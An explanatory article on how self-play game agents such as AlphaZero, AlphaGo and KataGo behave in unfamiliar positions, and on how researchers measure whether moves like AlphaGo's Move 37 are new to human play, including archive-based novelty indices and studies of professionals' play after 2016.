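# Out-of-distribution behaviour of self-play game-playing agents and how it is measured

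## Self-play training and the two meanings of out-of-distribution

In self-play training, a game-playing agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself and learns from the results. The best-known agent of this kind is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero began with the rules of each game and random moves, and did not train on human games. KataGo, an open-source Go program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, follow the same design.

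A position, move or idea is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is rare or absent in a reference distribution, so the term means little unless the reference is named. Research on self-play agents uses two references, which causes some confusion. To study novelty, researchers ask whether the agent plays moves and holds ideas that are absent from the human record, which is the games, moves and positions that human players have left. To study robustness, they ask whether the agent still plays well in positions unlike those in its training distribution, which is the range of positions that occurred in its own training games and how often they occurred.

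### The training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network, which takes a position s and returns p, a list that gives each legal move a probability, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Researchers speak of a policy network and a value network, but in AlphaZero these are two outputs of one network and share most of its weights.

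Before each move, a procedure named Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses p and v to look ahead. It builds a tree of continuations from the position on the board, one path at a time. At every position along a path it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has examined so far after move a, P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed the move, N(s) is the number of times it has passed through the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions. The second favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely followed, and it shrinks as the search follows them more often. When a path reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates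 it, and the search uses the resulting value v to update the averages of all the moves on the path. One such pass is called a visit, or simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives an example of how search can correct the network's first choice. The network may at first give a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value falls, and later visits go to a safer alternative. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability. These new probabilities, π, are usually a better guide to the position than p.

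AlphaZero picks a move on the basis of π, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game is over. The rules then supply the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity, the loss, over positions from many games:

ℓ = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p

The first part is the squared gap between the actual result and the predicted one. A forecast of 0.6 gives 0.16 if the player wins and 2.56 if the player loses. The second part is the sum of −π log p over all legal moves. It is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that the search visited often, so reducing it moves p towards π. (The 2017 preprint adds a small penalty on large weights.) The adjusted network plays the next games, its searches start from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. In chess, DeepMind ran it for 700,000 updates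 and 44 million games.

Very little in this loop comes from outside the agent. The rules supply the legal moves and the final result, but the policy is trained to match the agent's own search, which relies on the agent's own value estimates. If the network misjudges some type of position, training corrects the error only when the agent plays such positions, or similar ones, and the results differ from its predictions.

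### Elo and the number of visits

Most measurements of strength in this field use Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. If player A has rating R(A) and player B has R(B), A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give other figures. The usual scale has 10.)

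The rating of a self-play agent depends heavily on how many visits it gets. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind study that retrained AlphaZero on chess, rated the policy network without search about 1,000 points below the full agent. The rating of Braun's much smaller system rose with each increase in visits. Against the conventional chess engine Stockfish 13, held to fixed search limits, the network alone rated 1,658, and the same network with search reached 2,456 at 100 visits per move, 2,925 at 1,000, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000. The number of visits also affects which move is chosen. At 600 visits, the search settled on the same move as at 10,000 visits in only 72.4 per cent of positions. A statement that AlphaZero "misses" a move or "knows" an idea is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the network was tested alone or with search,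 and with how many visits.

### How the loop selects its own positions

AlphaZero's training games all begin from the normal starting position. The agent varies them by adding random noise to the policy probabilities at the root of each search and by sampling its moves. In chess, according to Zahavy and colleagues, it samples each of the first 30 moves with probability proportional to its visit count, then always plays the most visited move. The 2017 preprint mentions the sampling but not the 30-move limit, though it carries over unstated settings from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. A message on the Computer-go mailing list, *AlphaGo Zero self-play temperature*, quotes the AlphaGo Zero paper as using the 30-move rule to obtain a diverse set of positions.

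Suppose a move receives 8 of the 800 visits. During the first 30 moves, the agent will play it in about 1% of the games that reach that position. A line that needs four such moves in a row then has a chance of one in a hundred million, so it would be expected less than once in 44 million games, even if every game reached the line's first position. After move 30, such a line hardly ever appears unless the noise changes which move gets the most visits. Self-play therefore rarely covers lines that both copies avoid, even if they avoid them for bad reasons.

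Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, measured this narrowing. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, sampling moves only for the first ten moves of each game, and counted how many different positions the agent met at each depth. The slope of the curve decreased abruptly at depth ten, where the sampling stopped, and the count then declined gradually because many games had already ended. On a 9×9 Go board the curve stayed fairly level, since fewer games end early, so the size of the effect depends on the game. They then built a variant, Go-Exploit, that starts many of its training games from stored positions deeper in the game. Its value estimates were more accurate even on games that began from the normal start. In Connect Four its mean squared error was 0.151 to 0.170, depending on the version, against 0.196 for standard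 AlphaZero. Wider coverage probably explains only part of this difference. Go-Exploit's games are shorter, so it also learned from more than twice as many finished games in each training step, and each agent was tested on its own games rather than on a shared set.

Many later systems deliberately widen the range of training positions. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo starts games after several moves drawn from the policy network, or from slightly altered positions from earlier games. Braun started about half of his games after up to eight random moves and the other half from stored positions where the search had left a plausible alternative untried. The positions that are unfamiliar therefore differ between agents, and a finding about AlphaZero may not hold for KataGo.

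It also matters how recently an agent met a type of position, because these systems train on a store of recent positions in which new games replace the oldest ones. In Braun's run the store grew from 600,000 positions to a limit of 20 million. An agent may have met a type of position often in its first, weak games but rarely since, so it has had few chances to improve its early judgement of such positions to the level of its other judgements.

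### Inside and outside the two references

A position or idea can be in both the human record and the training distribution, in only one of them, or in neither.

Common chess openings fall within both the distribution of human games and that of AlphaZero's self-play games. Silver and colleagues took the twelve openings that each appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games, and found that AlphaZero had discovered every one independently and played it frequently during training.

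In shogi, an opening can be common among people but unusual for the agent. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero often played one of two especially common human openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

Conversely, a strategy can be familiar to the agent but new to people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered basic elements of human Go knowledge and then, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), developed nonstandard strategies beyond traditional knowledge of the game. It learned those strategies from its own games. The most famous claim of novelty, about Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is also based on a comparison with human play.

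Penrose positions, which are chess positions composed to mislead engines, are out-of-distribution in both senses. In some, one side has three bishops on squares of the same colour. This hardly ever happens in games between people, yet people can solve most of these puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues think it unlikely that AlphaZero met anything similar in self-play. They report no search of the training games, but their inference from how odd the positions are is reasonable. The example also shows that an unfamiliar position need not be difficult, since a human player who has never seen it can still reason that a blocked side cannot break through.

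Rarity is a matter of degree relative to either reference, and variety in an agent's play doesn't show that it plays moves that humans haven't. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero players with a reward for playing differently from one another, and looked at their choices in eight popular openings. The players disagreed about the best move, but grandmasters had already played every move they chose, including some niche ones.

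### Match results and rare moves

In the 2018 article, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. This score established its strength but not whether its moves were new, because a program could win by playing well-known kinds of move with fewer mistakes. Finding out whether a move is new requires comparing it with human games.

The score also doesn't show how well the agent copes with unfamiliar positions. The agent makes half of the moves in a match, so it tends to steer towards the sort of game it has practised. DeepMind tried to widen the test by starting matches from the common human openings. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of them, but it had played these openings frequently in training. A more demanding set of openings came from the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament between programs. Many of these starting positions favour one side,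 and both programs lost more games from them, though AlphaZero still won convincingly overall. These results are evidence of some breadth, but they are averages over openings that somebody had selected as worth playing, and such an average can hide a total failure on a rare type of position. KataGo, for example, has had a superhuman rating and still lost to opponents that researchers trained specifically against it. Those opponents steer the game towards cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring.

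A move's rarity does not make it good, either. Judging an unusual move takes a result, a deeper search or a proof. The untrained AlphaZero, which moved at random, must have left the human record within a few moves of almost every game, and it played very badly. The 2018 article describes a milder case in a note. For a match against a version of Stockfish with a fixed book of openings, DeepMind had AlphaZero randomise its opening moves slightly to avoid repeating the same games. The games became more varied, and AlphaZero lost more of them.

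### What search can and cannot repair

Search can compensate, within limits, for a network's errors about a position. If a line of play ends within reach of the search, the agent uses the true result given by the rules instead of the network's evaluation of that final position. If the game continues beyond the search, averaging helps. Silver and colleagues point out that MCTS averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search, the older method used by chess programs, passes on only the best line for each side, so the largest error can determine the decision.

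A good move is harder to find when the policy network gives it almost no probability. In the formula above, with c = 1.5 as in Braun's system, an unexamined move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.04 after 800 visits to the position. A win and a loss are 2 points apart on this scale. The search will keep skipping the move if another looks better by more than the bonus. After 100,000 visits the bonus is about 0.47, which is often enough for the search to try the move. The extra computation of a longer search can therefore make up for a poor first guess, which is one reason why results at different numbers of visits can disagree.

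Search is less able to correct value errors when they all point the same way. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, the positions a few moves further on usually belong to the same type, so averaging over thousands of them repeats the mistake. Trudeau and Bowling state that, in general, search improves on the policy only as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. Zahavy and colleagues saw search both correct the network and fail to correct it on the Penrose positions. In one drawn position, the network predicted a win for White and search correctly lowered the estimate to a draw. In another, which is also a draw with the right moves, search replaced a false win with a false loss.

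## How likely a human was to play Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Lee's 36th move was at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered with Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver as saying that Go players learn from a very young age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an account by someone who watched the game, the professional commentator Michael Redmond took the move for a transmission error and thought P7 would have been more normal.

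Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in October 2015, later analysed the Lee Sedol match with two leading Chinese professionals. In *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, Garlock (2016) reports Fan's view that AlphaGo was free to try radical new approaches and had invigorated the game with creative new strategies.

### Where the figure of one in 10,000 comes from

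After the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. It did not name a network as the source. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations", while Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, call it an estimate by the team. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". Leaving out the human changes the meaning, because AlphaGo itself may have been very likely to use the move.

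The most probable source is a network inside AlphaGo that predicted human moves. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes its several separate networks. DeepMind trained the main policy network on 28 million positions from games on the internet and tested it on another million. The network predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent, according to Google's *AlphaGo* announcement. A much smaller network, which AlphaGo used to play positions out quickly to the end of the game, was right only 24 per cent of the time but was 1,500 times faster. DeepMind then trained the main policy network further through self-play to make a second version, and used self-play games to train a value network.

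Without any search, the self-play version won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, while the human-trained version won 11 per cent. Yet AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the human-trained version. DeepMind suggested that the human-trained version worked better in search because it spreads its probability over a wider range of good moves. Plaat finds the choice surprising and thinks the reasons for it need more research.

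Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the human-trained network gave Move 37 its low probability and that the rest of the system selected the move anyway. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on DeepMind's description of the version that beat Fan Hui, and a later version played in Seoul. The inference also implies that Fan overstated AlphaGo's independence when he described it as "unconstrained by human biases", because a model of human play determined which moves the search examined first.

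### How the search could overrule it

Plaat gives AlphaGo's exploration constant c as 5. With that value, the formula in the previous section gives an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 a bonus of roughly 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position, and 0.5 after a million. A search of 10,000 visits would therefore probably try the move only if no other candidate was clearly better. Bailey found nothing in DeepMind's description to guarantee that the search examines every legal move at least once, and concludes that AlphaGo could easily have played a different move.

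Once the search had tried the move, the resulting positions needed a high value for AlphaGo to choose it. AlphaGo calculated this value by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a quick play-out. Bailey argues that the high value must have come from the value network, since the play-outs imitate people. This is plausible but not certain, because play-outs that imitate people from move 38 onwards could still end mostly in wins for Black, even if no person would have chosen move 37.

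### What 13.3 bits means

Researchers often express such a probability as surprise, in bits:

surprise = −log₂ p

A move with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Training on human games reduces the average surprise of the human moves. The second part of AlphaZero's loss has the same form as this average, but uses the search's output in place of the human's move.

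For p = 1/10,000, the surprise of Move 37 is 13.3 bits. After 36 moves with no captures, 325 of the 361 points on the board were empty. If a player chose among them at random, each would have a surprise of log₂ 325, or 8.3 bits. The difference is 4.9 bits, so Move 37 was about 31 times less likely under the human-move model than under random choice.

Most legal moves in a Go position have a probability about as low as the 1 in 10,000 estimated for Move 37, because a good model of human play gives nearly all of its probability to a few moves. Suppose that 20 plausible moves share 97 per cent. The other 305 share the remaining 3 per cent, which averages about 1 in 10,000 each. A person would very rarely play any particular one of these 305 moves, but would play one of them about three times in every hundred turns. So we cannot tell from the probability of one move how often people play moves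 that are equally surprising. For that we need the total probability of all the moves that the model rates as no more likely than this one, which DeepMind did not publish for Move 37.

Lee's move 78 in the fourth game of the same match, which helped him to his only win, is an example. Google gave the same figure for it, 1 in 10,000, so a human played a move that the model rated as just as unlikely for a human. The two players made more than 500 moves each over the five games, and Google gave the figure for only these two, both of which had already become famous. We can't tell from these figures whether AlphaGo played such moves more often than Lee did.

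It is also unclear how reliable the figure is. The network's 57 per cent accuracy measures how often its first choice matches the human's, but not whether humans play moves with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000 that often. A million test positions, each with hundreds of legal moves, would be enough to check this for such moves as a group. Even then, the figure would describe the kind of players whose internet games were in the data, and a player of Lee's strength may differ from them most in these rare choices.

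### Why the quality of the move needs its own test

A bad move can be as surprising as a brilliant one. If the network gives a pointless stone on the edge of the board a probability of 1 in 10,000, that move scores 13.3 bits, the same as Move 37.

A useful test also needs to measure the move's quality, for example by the difference in expected result between the move and the best alternative. A different strong program should evaluate the move, since an agent nearly always rates its own choice highly. A surprising move that doesn't lower the expected result may be a good idea that people had missed.

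AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides some evidence of this kind for Move 37. It reports an analysis by KataGo, which would have played the same move after first making one exchange of moves. KataGo is a much later program that did not learn from AlphaGo's games, so this result carries weight, but KataGo learned in a similar way and might share some of AlphaGo's errors.

The result of the game is weaker evidence. AlphaGo won, and the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report called the move "apparently" the turning point. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. But AlphaGo won three other games in the match without Move 37, and a stone near the centre has many chances to become useful over a hundred moves.

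### AlphaGo Zero, without the human games

AlphaGo had learned from people, so it could not show what self-play alone would produce. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, began with random play. The AlphaGo Zero paper compares its network with one of the same design trained on human games, testing how well each predicts moves from professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 per cent after three days of training, and a larger version reached 51.3 per cent after 40 days.

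AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves than the network trained on human games, but it was a much stronger player. It beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training, and after three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind's researchers suggested that it might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play, but the prediction results support a more limited conclusion. Without having seen a human game, the network still made the professional's move its first choice about half the time, only three to five percentage points less often than a network trained to imitate people. The human-trained network itself missed 46 per cent of the moves, and in many positions several moves are about equally good, so failing to match the professional's move is not evidence of a new idea.

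In another comparison in the paper, the program became stronger while predicting human moves slightly less accurately. Plaat notes that this happened when DeepMind combined the policy and value networks into one, which improved the value estimates and added about 600 Elo points.

The corner sequences show more directly how AlphaGo Zero's play resembled and differed from human play. Go players have refined these standard exchanges, called joseki, over many centuries. The paper shows five common human joseki that AlphaGo Zero discovered during training, and a timeline of the sequences it preferred at different stages. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer a variation that was new to them. Silver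 goes further in the interview, saying that the system found all the joseki that humans played, then discarded some, including one with a knight's move pincer, in favour of its own. The paper gives too few examples to confirm that it found all of them, but they show that AlphaGo Zero reached familiar and unfamiliar sequences by the same process, and that it used some of the familiar ones before dropping them.

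Some of these sequences are no longer unusual. Redmond, in a commentary for the American Go Association, said AlphaGo Zero's opening techniques had become quite popular among some young professionals, and Silver says its joseki are now normal in top-level competition. A model trained on recent human games would presumably assign these sequences higher probabilities than one trained on games from before 2016. Any measure of how surprising a move is therefore needs to specify when the human games were played as well as who played them.

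### Models of players at a given strength

AlphaGo's human-trained network gave one probability for people in general. Later models separate players by strength, which makes the human baseline much clearer. The best known are the Maia chess models, which researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft introduced in 2020. They trained nine networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using a different 100-point rating band for each, from 1100 to 1900. The networks predicted moves without search. Each was most accurate for players near its own level, and the highest accuracy was a little over 50 per cent.

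Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It can predict moves in the same position for players of many different strengths, and its predictions change more smoothly between levels than those of nine separate networks. If a move has a probability of 0.001 for players rated 1100 and 0.05 for players rated 1900, its surprise drops from 10 bits to 4.3. Such a drop would suggest that people learn the idea behind the move as they improve, while a strong move that stays surprising at every level is a better candidate for being outside human play.

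Claims that an agent has found something new usually concern what grandmasters know, but a model of human play has the least data about grandmasters, because they have played far fewer games than ordinary Lichess users. For Go, KataGo's developers released a human-move network in 2024 that takes a player's rank as an input and, for professionals, the year. One could use it to estimate how likely a professional in 2015 was to play Move 37, which is closer to what people usually take Google's figure to mean.

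### Distances between stones

In *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits*, Kwon (2020) tried to detect unusual play without a model of human moves by measuring the straight-line distance between each stone and the next one played. The data were 55 games that AlphaGo played against itself, 73,522 professional games from 1940 to January 2017, and more than 1.5 million games from two online platforms. Short distances were the most common in every group. Long distances were somewhat more frequent among professionals than among online players, and clearly more frequent in AlphaGo's games than in either of the other groups.

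To check whether the difference was due to the small sample, Kwon drew 55 professional games from 2016 at random, repeated the draw 10,000 times, and found it extremely unlikely that such a sample would look like AlphaGo's. The difference is probably real. But distance is a poor measure of skill, so it doesn't support Kwon's conclusion that AlphaGo's skill far exceeds that of humans. Two random points on a Go board are about ten lines apart on average, so a program that played at random would constantly make long jumps and, by this measure, look stronger than AlphaGo.

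There are problems with the comparison too. Players tend to jump around the board in the opening and to answer each other closely in a fight, but Kwon pooled all stages of the game, so a group of games that ended early would appear to contain more long jumps. The random samples of professional games also mix the styles of many players, whereas all 55 AlphaGo games come from one program playing itself. Fifty-five games by one professional with an expansive style would have been a fairer comparison. Kwon reads the stability of the professional distances since the 1940s as a sign that human skill has hardly changed, but it could equally mean that the measure does not respond to skill. (The table of professional games also prints a total of 146,263, almost twice the sum of its rows, though the text has the right number.)

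This measure captures little of what makes a move unusual. Kwon's method would count even Move 37, the most famous unusual move in Go, as an ordinary local reply because the stone was diagonally next to Lee's, a distance of 1.4 lines.

### New knowledge or recombination

The broader dispute is whether moves like this are new knowledge or only new combinations of what was already known. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) presents the program as a glimpse of AI's potential to "unearth new knowledge". Dharna and colleagues now defend that view for agents that learn from reward, in a collection of 26 anecdotes from over 100 researchers. They argue that such an agent does not merely reproduce known play more efficiently, because it keeps whatever earns a high reward, whether or not a human has done it before. Silver describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries",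 each building on the ones before it.

The collection consists of surprising cases, many told by people who built the systems, so it can show that such discoveries happen but not how often. It contains no measurement of how far Move 37 was from known play.

Bailey had found the move less remarkable nine years earlier. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, and AlphaGo had trained on millions of human positions and then played a huge number of games against itself. Bailey would have been more surprised if it had learned only the types of move that humans already played. Bailey would call the move creative only if creativity can be reduced to "sampling from probability distributions". Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, thinks Move 37 went beyond imitating experts, but that "true original invention will require something more", such as inventing a game as deep as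 Go.

Dharna and colleagues set out to answer the sceptical claim that a trained model can only interpolate between points in its training distribution. In the strict geometrical sense this is almost certainly false, since Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that new high-dimensional data almost never lie between the old data points. A looser version, that a model can only recombine familiar elements, is more plausible. The shoulder hit was an old technique, and AlphaGo played it one line higher than usual. On this reading Move 37 was a recombination, as many human innovations are.

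The main claim, however, was about the move's value rather than its shape. Any Go player could have imagined a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but players had no reason to think it was good there until AlphaGo's evaluation supplied one. KataGo's later analysis largely supports that evaluation, which counts as knowledge in a modest sense even if every element of the move was old. It is also compatible with interpolation, because AlphaGo may have met many similar positions in its own games. Neither Bailey nor Dharna and colleagues report searching AlphaGo's training games for such positions.

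AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, which makes it harder to defend the version of the recombination view that matters most to sceptics, that the machine only rearranges what people have given it. The same is true of M-FOS, a much smaller system that Dharna and colleagues describe, which learned to play simple repeated games. It arrived at a form of extortion, a way of pressing the other player into accepting a worse share, that human theorists had published no more than a decade earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the theorists had been slower, the strategy would have counted as a machine's discovery. Whether a strategy is new to people therefore depends partly on what people have already worked out, and the agent may find it the same way in either case.

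## Counting moves absent from the archives of human games

The figure for Move 37 probably came from a human-move model. A simpler test of whether a move is new is to search records of human games for it. Shin, Kim and colleagues did this for Go in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, from the commercial archive Games of Go on Disk, to examine how play changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

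The study measures how human professionals played after they had encountered the agents, so anything it implies about the agents themselves is an inference.

### The first unseen move

For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move at which the sequence of moves no longer matched the start of any earlier game in the archive. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves in the same order, but none continued with the same tenth move, then move 10 is the novel move. They looked only at the first 60 moves, because people seem to learn from AI mainly in that part of the game. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the novel move, so this game would score 50, and a game whose novel move was move 25 would score 35.

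The index compares sequences rather than positions, so two games that reach the same position by a different order of moves count as different. The same opening can also appear on a Go board in eight equivalent versions through rotation and reflection, which the article's definition does not mention. Unless games are aligned in some way, a familiar opening in an unusual corner would count as new. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) used the same archive and turned every game so that its first move fell in the top-right quadrant.

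Counting every new position in a game means little, because almost every position deep in a game is new. Suppose that each turn offers three good moves, that players choose among them at random, and that the archive holds 100,000 games. There are 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, so about 82 per cent of new games will still match an earlier game at move 10. About 17 per cent will match at move 12, fewer than 1 per cent at move 15, and about one in 35,000 at move 20. Nearly every new game therefore differs from all the archived games by move 15, even though every move in it is ordinary.

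Matching positions instead of sequences would help only a little. Beheim puts the number of possible seven-move openings at over 94 quadrillion, and ignoring move order would still leave about 650 trillion positions. In the archive, more than half of the novel moves occur before move 10, and 99 per cent of openings are unique by move 21. A count of new positions from move 21 onwards would be close to its maximum for beginners, professionals and AlphaGo.

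Scoring only the first departure avoids this problem, but the Novelty Index, like surprise, doesn't measure whether a move is good.

### The decision quality index

To judge quality, Shin and colleagues had KataGo choose its own move in each position and estimate the win rate after both its move and the human's. Their decision quality index (DQI) is

DQI = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

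If KataGo's move leads to a win rate of 54 per cent and the professional's to 51 per cent, the DQI is 97 per cent. KataGo simulated 10,000 "game patterns" for each of the 5.8 million moves, hence the article's total of 58 billion. These are presumably visits, not complete games.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each year relative to 1950, allowing for differences between players. Decision quality changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–2017. The Novelty Index trended downward before then, as expected, because each year's games add to the archive and later players have to play further into a game before their sequence of moves is no longer in it. After 2016–2017, the index rose sharply.

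To link the two, they compared the DQI of novel moves with that of all other moves, before and after the arrival of superhuman AI. Their regression, which controls for the player and the move number, implies the following differences in percentage points:

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| First unseen move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

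Professionals' novel moves improved by 1.11 points on average, and their other moves by 0.60. The difference of about 0.51 is the study's main evidence that novelty and quality are connected. But novel moves started out worse than other moves, and after improving they were still about 0.09 points worse.

Novel moves are also too few to account for much of the improvement. Each game has one, or about one move in 60, so by simple arithmetic they contributed only about 3 per cent of the average rise in DQI. An early departure might improve the moves that follow it, but this regression does not test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved quality by increasing novelty.

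### Copying, study and invention

Professionals may have copied moves from AI games, learned general ideas by studying with an AI program, or worked out new moves for themselves. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorised AI moves could explain the whole change.

About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the other moves still rose after 2016, and the Novelty Index also rose for novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Copying KataGo's first choice cannot explain these results, but players might have copied its second choice or another program's first choice.

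Moves 21 to 50 provide stronger evidence. Nearly every game is unique by then, so players can hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board, but move quality still rose. It also rose when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. Players had probably learned something general, although a sequence memorised for one corner could still help when the rest of the board was new.

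In another test, the researchers added 600,000 moves from AI games to the archive, dated them just before the arrival of superhuman AI, and recalculated the Novelty Index. If professionals had mostly copied such games, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as novel. The trend hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because 600,000 moves amount to only 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and a professional with a home computer could have studied other lines.

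There is better evidence that AI programs caused much of the improvement, whether through copying or study. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to a public AI program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it harder to attribute the change to something else that happened around 2017, though it doesn't prove that the army players made no progress.

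*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites research that compared 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between the two grew over time and rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public. Professionals were therefore moving closer to the agents' play even as they departed earlier from recorded human games. Some of the moves new to the archive were probably moves the programs already played, which is indirect evidence that the agents played outside the human record.

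However, this convergence makes the DQI harder to interpret. KataGo both supplies the best move and evaluates the human's, so players who adopt its choices score higher whether or not those choices are correct. KataGo is much stronger than any professional, and its evaluations are probably right on average. But the effects in the regression are around one percentage point or less, so a small bias that players learned from similar programs could account for part of them.

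Studying the agents directly would mean scoring their own games against the pre-2016 human archive. Shin and colleagues generated suitable games for their copying test, but added them to the archive. Another approach is to teach an agent's ideas to experts under controlled conditions, as DeepMind did when it taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters.

### More novelty, less variety

After 2016, professionals departed from previously recorded games earlier in play, but their openings became more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares opening patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first strong AI program available to the public. It defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play first developed.

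In the years before Leela, the four most common patterns together accounted for 8 to 13 per cent of the total. Afterwards their share reached 37 per cent. The most common pattern of the AI period had almost never occurred before, but rose to 18.7 per cent of the total. Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

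The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players can make better use of AI suggestions because the programs do not explain their moves. The study had no comparison group of players without access to AI, but the change came abruptly after many stable years.

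A change of fashion can raise the Novelty Index for some time even while play becomes less varied. Suppose everyone starts to play the same new sixth move. The first player to do so scores 54. The archive then holds only a few games with that move, so later players may depart from the archived games at move 8 or 9 even if they continue in the most ordinary way. In an old line with thousands of games, equally ordinary play might have matched an earlier game until move 15.

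Beheim found a much smaller change in the first two moves of 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The diversity of these opening pairs had reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when superhuman AI arrived. Their frequencies shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and the main families of openings stayed the same. The first two moves are usually in different corners, so this result does not conflict with the concentration that Choi and colleagues found within a corner.

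The longer record also shows that Japanese professionals changed opening theory far more in the early 20th century than anyone did after 2016. In Beheim's view, AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, but not necessarily to those in 2016.

### A creativity score for chess

Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, combine an archive search with a measure of quality in a single score. They define the creativity of a chess move as

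C = N^α · V^β · S^γ

where N is newness, V is value, S is surprise, and the exponents determine how much each one counts. Because the formula multiplies the three, a move that lacks any of them scores zero. A pointless move that nobody has played before therefore earns nothing, whereas a formula that added the parts would give it some credit.

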